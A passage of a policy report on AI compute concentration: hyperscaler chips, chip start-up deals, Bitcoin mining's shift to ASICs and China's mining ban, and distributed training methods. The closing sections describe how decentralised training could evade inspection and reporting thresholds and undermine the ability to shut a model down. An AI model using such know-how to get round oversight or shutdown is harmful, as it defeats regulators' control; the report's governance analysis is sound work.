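Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson (1986) looked instead at existing firms' skills. They called a major technical change competence-enhancing if it builds on those skills and competence-destroying if it requires new ones. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they expected few new companies after the first kind of change and many after the second. Data on airlines, cement and minicomputers supported this, although the airlines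 had gone through no competence-destroying change.

For AI hardware, the prediction depends on whose skills the change affects. A chip that computed with light would make much of a GPU designer's knowledge obsolete, but its operator would still have to build sites, buy power and find customers. The theory therefore predicts many new chip vendors and few new operators. If a wave of new operators followed a change that left operators' skills intact, that would count against the theory.

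Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, combine the two theories. They argue that established firms can benefit even from a technology that makes their technical skills obsolete, provided it needs specialised assets that they own. Biotechnology start-ups, for example, formed alliances with drug companies. If the assets are generic, established firms lose. Electronic calculators rarely needed repair and any office-equipment shop could sell them, so the makers of electromechanical calculators had little to offer the newcomers. Data from four industries over 26 years broadly supported both predictions.

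If data centers are generic, the hyperscalers are in a weaker position. But Rothaermel and Hill also expect cash to matter most in that case, because an established firm with nothing else to offer a start-up can still buy the start-up. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of cancer drug research, adds that established firms' success in research also depends on their access to the new skills. A hyperscaler can get those skills by hiring chip designers or buying a company that employs them.

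Clayton Christensen's theory starts from customers, and *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a study of disk drives. Established companies led when new drives had more capacity, which their customers wanted. New companies led when drives became smaller, lighter and more rugged without improving capacity. Christensen called the first kind of change sustaining and the second disruptive. Established firms tend to neglect a disruptive product because their best customers can't use it and its profit margins are low. The entrant sells it to people who have modest needs or had no such product before, and then improves it.

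A chip that makes training cheaper in a large data center is a sustaining innovation, so hyperscalers should adopt it readily. A disruptive machine might be a small, air-cooled one that was too weak for frontier models but useful to a clinic that couldn't send patient data to a cloud. It would spread frontier compute only if it later became good enough for frontier models. If a start-up took the hyperscalers' best customers just by offering faster chips, that would be hard to explain with Christensen's theory. It would be less of a problem for the theory if hyperscalers led the market for small machines, since Christensen and colleagues found that some established firms had survived disruption by setting up separate business units.

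### Building chips in-house

Google began designing its TPU in 2013, after calculating that it would have to double its data-center computing if each user searched by voice for three minutes a day. The first version, installed in 2015, could only run models, but the next one, announced in 2017, could also train them. TPUs now provide about three quarters of Google's compute, according to Epoch AI, while the other hyperscalers still rely mostly on Nvidia.

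Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $350 million and announced its Trainium chip in 2020. Anthropic uses a million Trainium2 chips, which are equivalent to about 650,000 H100s by rated 8-bit speed, or about a quarter of the computing power Amazon owned at the end of 2025.

All three theories could have predicted this. Google and Amazon had the data centers and the customers, they could get the design skills, and their customers wanted cheaper computing. The two chips therefore don't help much in choosing between the theories. Both are also digital silicon, and a hyperscaler might find an optical processor harder to design.

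In-house chips have made ownership more concentrated. They are the main reason the five hyperscalers' share of all AI compute is 11 percentage points higher than their share of Nvidia compute. The effect is probably smaller than that gap, because Google would have bought more GPUs without TPUs.

### Buying or licensing a start-up's technology

Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, had worked on Google's TPU. In December 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia, and that Ross and other staff, including its president, Sunny Madra, would join Nvidia. Groq would stay independent and keep running its cloud service. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026) values the deal at about $20 billion, less than a third of what Nvidia later earned in one quarter.

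The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq could in principle offer the same technology to Google. But much technical knowledge is what Teece calls tacit, meaning that people can pass it on only by demonstrating it, and some of the people who could do so now work for Nvidia. Former Groq engineers have sued the board, saying that the deal gave Nvidia both the technology and the team behind it (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). Groq itself plans to install Nvidia racks built on Groq's technology, which would make it Nvidia's customer.

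Nvidia is a vendor, so its capture of Groq's technology need not change who operates the machines. If Nvidia sells the new racks to the same mix of customers as its GPUs, the hyperscalers will end up with about the same share of both. AMD's purchase of Taalas could work the same way.

An operator or lab that buys a chip company has more reason to keep the chips for itself. Anthropic discussed buying MatX, an AI chip start-up, for about $7 billion, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic хотела купить разработчика ИИ-чипов MatX за $7 млрд, но позже передумала* (2026), which cites Reuters. The companies then discussed a partnership instead, which would leave MatX freer to sell to others. The reason for the change is not public.

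### Orders from a few large customers

A new chip company can also stay independent but depend on an anchor customer, whose order is large enough to pay for much of the development. Teece describes a similar bargain behind Apple's LaserWriter printer. Canon agreed to supply copier parts only after Apple contracted to pay for a certain number of them.

Qualcomm (2026), best known for its phone chips, announced in September that it would develop several generations of custom inference chips with Amazon, as well as optical links for Amazon's data centers. *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amazon can buy 25 million Qualcomm shares, a right it earns in stages as it buys up to $60 billion of chips. If the right is worth the $4 billion in the headline, it amounts to a rebate of about 7%, which a small operator could hardly negotiate.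 Amazon would get a new supplier, and the machines would still be in its own data centers. Other operators may get some of Qualcomm's chips too, since Stanciuc also reports that Qualcomm is a named supplier for the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories".

Cerebras has found customers both inside and outside the largest cloud companies. In the first half of 2024, 87% of its revenue came from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Cerebras had $26 billion of unfilled orders by the end of September 2026, a significant part of them from OpenAI. It had recently signed deals with Amazon and Oracle, and in November it added Microsoft, with revenue expected to start in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. Wheatley suspects that the newer deals are small, because total orders had grown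 by only $1 billion since August. Cerebras will have to grow a great deal to fill its orders, which would take 27 years at the roughly $950 million of revenue it expects for 2026.

Cerebras is also becoming an operator. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company earned $141.9 million from cloud and other services in the third quarter and $68.9 million from hardware. A year earlier, hardware had brought in $96.8 million and services about $39 million. Cerebras gives OpenAI a supplier outside the hyperscalers, but a large part of the new compute would still serve OpenAI, one of the largest existing users.

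Anthropic's deal with the British start-up Fractile is much less advanced. *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an initial agreement for Anthropic to buy roughly $250 million of chips, which will not be ready until 2027. As late as 11 November, 东方财富网's *Anthropic对获取英国芯片初创公司Fractile的芯片表现出兴趣* (2026) reported only that Anthropic had shown interest in the chips. At 2025 prices, $250 million would buy about 8,000 H100s, while Anthropic was already using the equivalent of 1.2 million. The deal matters much more to Fractile, which investors valued at around $1 billion in May and which was discussing a $6.5 billion valuation by August.

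A simple formula shows how much such deals could affect concentration. Let *v* be the new vendor's share of the year's new compute, *a* the share of its chips that the large operators take, and *h* the share they take of all other chips. Their share of the new compute is then

va + (1 − v)h

Suppose *h* is 65% and the new vendor supplies 10% of new compute. The large operators get 68.5% of new compute if they buy all of the vendor's chips, 65% if they buy 65% of them, and 58.5% if they buy none. If the vendor supplied only 1%, their share could vary by at most one percentage point. Cerebras's expected revenue for 2026 is about 0.13% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest that year, so its choice of customers has hardly any effect on concentration yet.

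| Route | Example | Is the vendor new? | Effect on concentration among operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler builds its own chip | Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium | Yes, the operator itself | Rises if it keeps the chips |
| An existing vendor buys or licenses the technology | Nvidia and Groq, AMD and Taalas | No | Unchanged if its mix of customers stays the same |
| A lab buys a chip company | Anthropic and MatX, discussed and dropped | Perhaps, but outsiders might not get the chips | Falls if the lab runs them itself, unchanged if a hyperscaler does |
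| A hyperscaler is the anchor customer | Amazon and Qualcomm | Yes | Unchanged, or slightly higher |
| A lab is the anchor customer | OpenAI and Cerebras, Anthropic and Fractile | Yes | Depends on who runs the chips; Cerebras adds an operator |

### Nvidia, neoclouds and labs that leave the hyperscalers

Nvidia is the best example of a newcomer that established companies did not capture. It started in 1993 making graphics chips, mainly for video games. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images much better than its competitors. At the time, Intel's general-purpose processors handled most data center computing. Intel later bought two AI-chip start-ups, Nervana in 2016 and Habana in 2019, but neither purchase made it a serious rival to Nvidia.

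Nvidia's rise fits Christensen's theory fairly well. A gaming card could not replace a server processor in most work, but it could do many multiplications at once, which suited a small group of researchers whom Intel had little reason to court. Teece's theory helps explain why Nvidia then kept its lead. Developers had written a lot of code for CUDA, Nvidia's own software, so a rival could not succeed by copying the chip alone.

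Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already major cloud companies when AI work moved to GPUs, and they are still among the largest owners of compute. The change of vendor also brought in new operators. CoreWeave, founded in 2017, and xAI, founded in 2023, together owned about 7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Neoclouds could grow because Nvidia sold them chips and, in some cases, helped them borrow. Google would have had little reason to do the same for a competing cloud company.

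Frontier labs may be better able than start-ups to reduce the hyperscalers' share, since they already have the customers. In July 2026, Anthropic was in early talks with Samsung about making a custom chip but had not committed to a design, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026). In August, SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to develop its own chip. Anthropic also hired a Google chip veteran for its compute team that month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). It is using its own AI models to help design the chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*.

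If Anthropic put such chips in the data centers it plans to lease, it could run a large part of its compute without a hyperscaler. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 15% of all those sold. If they had owned that compute instead of renting it from the five hyperscalers, the hyperscalers' share would have been about 57%, though the five hyperscalers and the two labs together would still have owned 71%. This calculation overstates the hyperscalers' loss, because OpenAI already rented some of its compute from CoreWeave. A regulator would have to deal with seven large owners instead of five, and it would lose the cloud companies' independent records of what the two labs were doing.

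Labs can buy chips directly without developing a new one, as Anthropic did when it ordered TPUs from Broadcom. A chip of its own would make Anthropic less dependent on Google's designs, but the company would still need a foundry and partners with land and power.

### Why a list of acquisitions is misleading

A list of chip start-ups that large companies have bought makes capture look inevitable because it leaves out the start-ups that succeeded on their own. Suppose investors back 20 start-ups, of which 14 fail, four sell themselves to large companies and two succeed on their own. The list would include only the four that were sold, although two of the six surviving companies stayed independent.

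Counting companies can also hide how much compute each one supplied. Nvidia would count as one independent success, yet it supplied about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Intel's purchases of Nervana and Habana would count as two captures, although those companies supplied very little of it. A fairer test would be to take every AI-chip company founded in a given period, including the failures, and find out who runs the compute each one supplied.

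Teece's examples have a similar weakness, because EMI is famous for having lost its market. Rothaermel and Hill's evidence is stronger here because they followed whole industries over many years, though four industries is still a small sample.

### Conditions under which capture would fail

Today's large operators are least likely to capture new hardware if it works well in small numbers and in ordinary buildings. Thousands of companies besides the hyperscalers could then buy it.

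The vendor would also have to stay independent and sell to anyone. Strong patents, or software that customers have built their work around, would help prevent copying, but refusing a takeover may be harder. The $7 billion that Anthropic considered paying for MatX is about 3% of Amazon's 2026 capital budget, so a hyperscaler could offer a promising company's founders far more than the company's current sales would justify.

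Smaller buyers would need to be able to get the machines early on. If a start-up can make 10,000 machines a year and has promised 9,000 to Amazon, its other customers have to share the remaining 1,000, even if it wants to sell them more. A large first customer that isn't a hyperscaler, as G42 was for Cerebras, would help smaller buyers only if it left enough machines for them.

Large operators might also be slow to respond to new hardware. Google has spent more than a decade on TPUs and their software, and it might underrate a design that made both obsolete. OpenAI has promised to use only Nvidia equipment at its Ohio campus. Such delays would give newcomers time to grow, but a company with Google's money could still enter the market late.

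Nvidia met several of these conditions. It stayed independent, had software that was hard to replace, and sold to many small cloud companies, yet the five hyperscalers own about 60% of the compute from its chips. Those chips did not meet the condition of being useful in small numbers, at least for frontier training. A commercial version of IBM's NorthPole rack would come closer, but even if the hyperscalers lost customers for small models, they could still keep most frontier compute.

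## Bitcoin mining's move from GPUs to ASICs

Bitcoin miners started with ordinary computer processors in 2009, moved to GPUs in 2010, and began replacing those in 2013 with ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, chips built for one kind of task). This history is the closest thing to a test of whether new hardware changes how many firms operate the machines.

Bitcoin is a digital currency, and computers around the world keep copies of its record of payments. Miners compete to add the next block of payments to the record. A miner combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and puts the result through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random. If the output is below a target, the miner wins newly created bitcoins (50 per block at first, 3.125 since 2024) and the users' fees. Otherwise the miner tries another number. A miner's hash rate is the number of tries per second.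 About every two weeks, the software adjusts the target so that a block takes ten minutes on average, however many machines are running. Faster machines therefore help a miner take a larger share of the total reward but don't increase it.

### From processors to specialised chips

The table's speeds and power use for each generation of hardware come from Taylor (2017), except the Intel processor's power use, which is the manufacturer's rating.

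| Hardware | Billion hashes per second | Watts | Joules per trillion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel six-core processor | 0.033 | 130 | 3,900,000 |
| AMD 7970, a GPU | 0.675 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 0.86 | 39 | 45,000 |
| ASICMiner USB stick, an early ASIC | 0.33 | 2.5 | 7,600 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9, with 189 ASICs | 13,500 | 1,323 | 98 |

Mining software for GPUs appeared in September 2010. Enthusiasts hung five graphics cards over one cheap motherboard, and one built a data center of 69 GPUs with household fans. Each card drew up to 300 watts, so even before ASICs existed, the more successful miners moved their machines out of their homes and into warehouses with cheap industrial electricity.

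FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure) followed in June 2011. They used as little as a fifth of the energy GPUs needed for the same work, but they cost more to buy and took a year or two to pay off. Few miners had that long before the first ASICs arrived in January 2013. By June 2024, the average machine in use needed 28 joules per trillion hashes, about a ten-thousandth of what the AMD card had needed, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025).

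The ASICs that replaced GPUs came from newcomers rather than from Nvidia and AMD, the GPU suppliers. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early Bitcoin users organised and paid for a new industry whose machines far outperformed anything from Intel, Nvidia or AMD. Preparing a chip for manufacture cost about $500,000, and Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company, took more than $250,000 in advance orders on the first day. Three Chinese founders started ASICMiner partly to prevent Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier, and raised about $160,000 by selling shares online.

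Most firms that tried to build mining ASICs didn't last. Taylor counted more than 37 attempts by 2017, when the two main known competitors were Bitfury and Bitmain. Some firms failed because a rival delivered large numbers of efficient machines a few months earlier. Total hash rate was growing so fast that a typical machine made 57% of its lifetime earnings in its first three months, so a miner who received one three months after everyone else missed more than half of what it could earn. Large miners negotiated to get the first batches, which would be an advantage with any hardware that improved this quickly.

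### Makers of machines, miners and pools

Concentration in Bitcoin mining depends on which firms one counts. Some companies make the machines, others own and run them, and most miners join a pool, which combines many miners' hash rates and divides the rewards.

The makers of mining machines are by far the most concentrated group. Between June and September 2024, the University of Cambridge surveyed 49 mining firms that had nearly 48% of the world's hash rate. Bitmain machines provided 82% of these firms' capacity, MicroBT machines 15% and Canaan machines 2%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 6,950 out of 10,000. American miners were more willing than others to take part, so the worldwide shares may differ somewhat.

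Mining pools exist because a small miner rarely wins a block alone. In July 2017, someone with one Antminer S9 had about one chance in 444,000 of winning any given block, an average wait of eight and a half years. In a pool, the same miner got small, regular payments. The first pools appeared in November 2010, two months after the first GPU mining software and more than two years before ASICs.

In the second half of 2024, the four largest mining pools (Foundry, Antpool, ViaBTC and F2Pool) had 78% of the hash rate. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, was about 1,990 for all pools. Actual concentration may be higher, because some pools that look independent use block templates from another provider.

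A pool's operator chooses which payments go into a block, but the miners own the machines and can switch pools almost immediately. In 2014 a pool called Ghash.io came close to half of the total hash rate. Many members left because a miner or group with more than half can rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins twice, although the pool had apparently not planned an attack. *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*, by Cong, He and Li, gives an economic reason to doubt that one pool will take over. According to the summary in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021), a larger pool can charge higher fees, which slow its growth. A government that regulated mining only through the pools would have few firms to deal with, but the miners could easily switch to pools it didn't regulate.

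The miners themselves are harder to count. Bitcoin's record of payments is public, and pools pay each miner roughly in proportion to hash rate. In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2022) identified miners by tracing payments from the 20 largest pools, except for four Chinese ones whose accounts were mixed up with those of currency exchanges. They wrote a separate algorithm for each pool because each had its own way of passing rewards through several layers of addresses.

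Makarov and Schoar found that the top 10% of miners controlled 90% of capacity and the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, controlled close to half. After allowing for rewards they couldn't trace, they estimated that it took 55 to 60 miners to make up half of all capacity at the end of 2020. The true number could be lower, because about half of the capacity belonged to miners who had their rewards sent straight to an exchange, and they had to count each address receiving those rewards as a separate miner even if one company had several.

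AI compute is much more concentrated than even Bitcoin mining. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own 55% of AI compute. If 50 miners are 0.1% of all Bitcoin miners, the top 10% are about 5,000, and a regulator would have to deal with all of them to reach 90% of mining capacity.

| Group | Largest members | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of machines, mid-2024 | Bitmain 82%, MicroBT 15%, Canaan 2% | About 6,950 |
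| Pools, second half of 2024 | Foundry 36%, Antpool 20%, ViaBTC 14%, F2Pool 9% | About 1,990 |
| Miners, end of 2020 | 55 to 60 miners with half of capacity | No estimate |

### Why small differences in cost matter so much

Doubling a miner's machines roughly doubles its expected reward, so one might expect a market with thousands of similar miners. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, show why this is unlikely. In their model, miners compete for a fixed reward, and each decides how much hash rate to buy. A miner whose cost per unit is c ends up with a share of

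1 − c/c*

where c* is the cost at which mining stops being worthwhile. Its value is whatever makes the shares add up to 100%.

Suppose one miner has a cost of 0.80 and a hundred others have a cost of 1.00. Then c* is 1.008, the low-cost miner has 20.6% of the hash rate, and each of the others has 0.8%. In general, a miner whose costs are 20% below some active competitor's must have at least 20% of all hash rate.

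The model also shows why people stopped mining at home. An Antminer S9 cost about $2,000, and a year's electricity for it in an average American home cost about the same. A miner who paid half as much for power would have spent $3,000 in the first year instead of $4,000, or 25% less. Home miners stay in the market only if their competitors' percentage advantages add up to less than 100, so four such competitors would be enough to drive them out. The calculation doesn't depend on the machine being an ASIC, so a GPU miner with expensive electricity would have had the same problem.

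A machine that halved everyone's costs would also halve c*, so every miner's share would stay the same. The same is true of an AI chip that everyone can buy at the same price. Hardware changes the shares only if it benefits some miners more than others.

Economies of scale would concentrate mining further. If a miner's reward grew slightly faster than its investment, in proportion to the investment raised to the power 1.05, there would be room for at most 21 miners. With a power of 1.1, the limit would be 11. Large miners can get such an advantage from, for example, cheaper cooling and electrical equipment.

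The version of *Bitcoin* published in 2022 adds a market in which miners can sell machines to each other. In this model, the miner with the most efficient hardware dominates production and sells to its competitors, though it may also mine. Bitmain fits this prediction well, since 95% of its revenue came from selling mining hardware, according to its 2018 prospectus. Because the leading maker sold its machines instead of keeping them, the extreme concentration among makers did not spread to miners. Nvidia's sales to neoclouds have had a similar effect in AI.

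### Whether better machines help small miners

Capponi and colleagues think earlier models overstated concentration because they let the cheapest miner grow without limit. Real miners need cheap electricity, and any one supplier has only so much of it to sell. A miner's profit in their model is

R × h/H − c × h − (γ/2) × h²

where R is the total reward, h the miner's hash rate, H everyone's hash rate combined and c the cost per hash. The last term is the cost of running short of cheap power. It grows with the square of h, so it is a burden mainly for the largest miners. The larger γ is, the sooner they run into it.

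The last term can greatly increase the number of miners, because with it the largest miners can't take the whole market and less efficient ones survive. Without it, the least efficient of 20 active miners could have costs only about 5% above the average.

Better hardware then helps small miners more, because they usually start with worse machines. Suppose mining costs 4 cents per unit on the newest machine, 5 cents on a large miner's existing machines and 9 cents on a small miner's. If each miner replaces enough machines to close half the gap with the newest machine, the large miner's cost falls to 4.5 cents and the small miner's to 6.5. The small miner's cost goes from 80% above the large miner's to 44% above. The large miner can't expand as much as it would like in response, so it loses some of its share.

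The model also predicts that a higher reward spreads mining among more firms, whereas in Arnosti and Weinberg's model the reward doesn't affect any firm's share. Makarov and Schoar's data support Capponi and colleagues' prediction. Between 2015 and 2017, fewer than 50 miners typically held half of all capacity. After the price of Bitcoin soared in 2017, the number rose to as many as 250 in early 2018, then fell below 50 again by the end of 2020. Small miners seem to enter when prices are high and leave when prices fall, while the largest ones stay.

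Capponi and colleagues' own statistical evidence is less direct. They found that when the reward rose by 10%, total hash rate rose by only about 3% over the following three months. Limits on cheap power could explain this, but so could long delays in delivering machines, which they also mention.

Their optimism about small miners depends on those miners being able to buy the new machines. Surveys they cite found that small miners had trouble raising money for upgrades and getting the latest hardware in time. If large miners get the first batches, as Taylor found, a new machine widens the gap between large and small miners before it narrows it. The model is also about replacing old ASICs with better ones, so it doesn't show that the original move from GPUs helped small miners.

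### China's ban

Before 2021, most Bitcoin mining took place in China. Makarov and Schoar estimated China's share at about 70%, based on which currency exchanges miners used to sell their rewards. A power cut in April 2021 let them check this method. After a coal-mine accident, the government cut off electricity in part of Xinjiang for a weekend, and the world's hash rate fell by over 35%. Of 5,012 miners they followed closely, 460 lost all their income. These miners had mostly used the exchanges that Makarov and Schoar had classified as Chinese, or the international exchange Binance.

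Chinese authorities started closing mines in May and June 2021 and announced a nationwide ban in September. They had many advantages, including full jurisdiction, control of the electricity grid and an industry that had made little effort to hide.

The University of Cambridge's research centre on digital finance was then publishing a map of Bitcoin mining based on the internet addresses of miners in a few pools. The map put China's share at about 44% in May 2021 and at zero in July and August. The share was back to about 22% in September and was about 21% in January 2022, when the series ended. Many miners had probably never stopped and had disguised their location for a while by connecting through foreign servers, since they are unlikely to have rebuilt that much capacity in a month.

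The miners who did leave took their machines with them. By January 2022, the map showed about 38% of mining in the United States and 13% in Kazakhstan, which soon introduced restrictions of its own. The ban had little lasting effect on the worldwide hash rate, which dropped sharply in the summer but was 18% higher at the end of 2021 than a year earlier, according to the University of Cambridge's figures.

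The covert mining required a remarkable amount of electricity. A 21% share of the hash rate at the end of 2021 was about 35 million trillion hashes per second. This would have taken 3.5 gigawatts with Antminer S9s, and 1 gigawatt even with machines as efficient as the 2024 average, about half as much as OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. But miners could split this load among thousands of small sites, whose electricity bills would look like those of ordinary workshops or farms. Local officials may also have tolerated some of these sites.

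Nobody has good figures for later mining in China. No miner in the 2024 survey reported any hash rate there, but the survey report cites some accounts of mining on a much smaller scale and others that still give China a meaningful share.

The ban supports the weak reading of the argument from concentration. A government could drive perhaps half of a large industry out of the country, but it couldn't stop the rest from operating. Whether this counts as success depends on the aim. China's ban saved a lot of electricity, but a ban on dangerous AI training would have failed if it left a fifth of the world's compute in hidden sites that could work together on a training run.

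### Coins designed to resist ASICs

Designers of some other digital currencies tried to keep mining open to ordinary computers. Ethereum's mining puzzle required constant reading from several gigabytes of data, so speed depended mainly on memory, which GPUs already had plenty of. Some ASICs for Ethereum appeared in 2018, but GPUs stayed competitive until Ethereum gave up mining in 2022. Monero went further and since 2019 has required miners to run randomly generated programs, a task suited to the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

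Coins designed to resist ASICs, such as Monero, show the effect of hardware more clearly than Bitcoin alone does, because their miners also compete for rewards in proportion to computing power. Their designers kept specialised machines from taking over, so people could mine with computers they already owned. But small miners still needed pools to get a steady income, so a few pools could come to coordinate much of the mining even when many people owned the machines. In August 2025 a project called Qubic paid Monero miners more than ordinary pools did, and attracted enough of them to replace six blocks of the currency's record.

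Small coins are also vulnerable to rental, because an attacker can hire enough hash rate for a few hours without owning any machines. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began monitoring digital currencies in June 2019 and detected more than 40 successful majority attacks within two years, according to Capponi and colleagues. Attackers had apparently rented hash rate for some of them. Nobody could have predicted those attacks by counting the owners of mining machines.

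### Differences between mining and AI

Taylor explains that each attempt to find a valid hash is independent of the others. A thousand mining machines in separate garages can therefore do as much useful work as a thousand in one building, and they need only a slow internet connection. The chips in a frontier training run, however, constantly exchange results. A hidden network of small AI sites would be much less useful than a hidden network of miners, unless developers found ways to train with far less communication.

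Electricity also makes up a much larger share of costs in mining than in AI. The Antminer S21 Pro, a recent mining machine, costs $6,318 and draws about 3.5 kilowatts. At $45 per megawatt-hour, the median price miners reported in the Cambridge survey, running it for five years costs about $6,900, slightly more than the machine. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs less than a tenth as much as the chip, even at a higher price per kilowatt-hour. Cheap power can make a small miner competitive with a large one, as in Capponi and colleagues' model, but a small AI company with cheap power would still need the money for chips. Power could still limit the largest AI operators, because they have to wait for grid connections.

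AI firms also have more reason to be large than miners do. A miner with 1% of the hash rate can expect about 1% of the reward, but a lab with only 1% of the compute needed for a frontier model can't train one. Labs also have large fixed research costs, and their customers may strongly prefer the best model.

Mining leaves behind nothing comparable to a trained model. A hidden mine stops contributing to the network the day the police close it, but if they close a hidden AI data center after a training run, someone may already have copied the model. Even a short violation could therefore defeat a ban on training.

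A mining ASIC can only compute hashes, so anyone who finds a thousand of them knows what they are for. An AI regulator's work would be easier if the same were true of GPUs.

### How much the hardware explains

When ASICs arrived, Bitcoin's price was rising and GPU miners were already moving into warehouses. One bitcoin went from $1 in April 2011 to $1,242 in November 2013. The number of new bitcoins per block halved to 25 in that time, but each block's new coins were still worth about 600 times as much, which would have attracted professional firms whatever machines they used. Makarov and Schoar's data start in 2015, so they don't cover how concentrated miners were before the change to ASICs. The best available evidence comes from the years after it, when the number of miners who together held half of all capacity rose about fivefold and fell back again, although the basic kind of hardware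 stayed the same. Bitcoin's price seems to have strongly affected concentration in those years.

The new chips had a clearer effect on who could mine. In 2011, anyone with a good gaming computer could try mining at almost no extra cost. By 2014, a newcomer had to buy a machine that was useless for anything else and might be obsolete within a year. The change favoured people who mined for a living, though it didn't determine whether there would be 50 large miners or 250.

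The case therefore supports part of the argument that market structure matters more than the underlying hardware. A complete change of chip brought in new vendors, one of which became even more dominant than Nvidia is in AI. Cheap electricity and early delivery still favoured large miners, as they would have with other machines. But the hardware did affect how easily people could start mining and, as the Chinese ban shows, how easily they could hide. AI hardware that worked as well in a thousand small sites as in one large one would make operators harder to control, even if the largest of them kept most of the market.

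Miners' hardware also affected how easily they could move into AI. CoreWeave first mined Ethereum on GPUs and could turn to renting out GPUs for AI. Bitcoin miners' ASICs were no use for AI, so a company like IREN had to buy new chips to make the same move. But IREN already had the land and grid connections that AI companies were having trouble getting.

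## Training methods and cheaper models that could spread capability without new hardware

Newer training methods let chips exchange results much less often, so developers could spread a training run across distant sites. Running a model of a given ability is also getting cheaper very quickly. Either change could weaken governments' tools for controlling AI compute, even if the chips and their owners stay the same.

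### Why training needs fast links

To divide up a training run, developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. Each group works out how it would adjust every parameter. The groups then average their adjustments, so that the copies stay identical, and go on to the next batch of text. Each exchange takes roughly

time = 2 × parameters × bits per number ÷ connection speed

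Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. If machines exchange updates as 32-bit numbers and upload 60 million bits per second, each exchange would take about 8 days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take more than 5,000 years.

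Researchers at Google DeepMind eased this problem in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips adjusts its own copy of the model many times before the groups average their results. They found that a group could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. Developers can save more time by compressing the numbers the groups exchange.

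These savings make training less efficient because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a run in one place. The penalty is therefore much larger for thousands of small contributors than for a company linking a few large sites.

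### One operator with several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent contributors supply machines and nobody is in overall charge. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both.

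Companies turn to distributed training mainly because they can't get enough power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. In about 100 days, the sites could train a model with 100 times as much compute as Grok 4 used. The 4,800 kilometres of fibre and the switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer one large campus if they could get enough power for it, because long links can fail and every site needs its own permits.

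The servers for such a run would cost about $150 billion, so only a few companies could attempt it. An agency would have to inspect 23 sites instead of one, but each would be large enough to find easily, and a single company would be responsible for all of them. Officials would need to count a company's linked sites together, as the American licence rule of November 2026 already does. Oversight would be harder if the sites were in several countries, because no single government could inspect the whole run.

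Google has since used a newer version of its method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing connections between data centers can provide. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In separate tests, models trained in the two ways scored almost the same on benchmarks (64.1% and 64.4%). Google can also combine old and new TPUs in one run, so it can keep using chips it might otherwise have retired from training.

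Most of these benefits go to a company that already owns many data centers and several generations of chips. Kryś and colleagues expected this, arguing that the largest operators can quickly adopt any improvement in decentralised training that beats their own methods.

### Many contributors to one model

Decentralised training could weaken levers at all three levels. Inspectors would have to find many small sites. A cloud company would see only its own customers' part of the run, and nothing of contributors who used their own machines. Ansari reports that software for recognising training jobs becomes less accurate when the training is spread across providers. A rule for developers needs a developer to hold responsible, and a fully decentralised project might not have one.

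A training run spread across many sites could also be hard to stop. Kryś and colleagues explain that a network can reorganise itself when a machine drops out, so closing one site would not end the run. They call the ability to halt a model "shutdownability", and warn that networks without a central organiser could undermine it both during training and once the model is in use.

Training methods that need less communication also make it more practical for a single developer to split a training run among several cloud companies and stay below a reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

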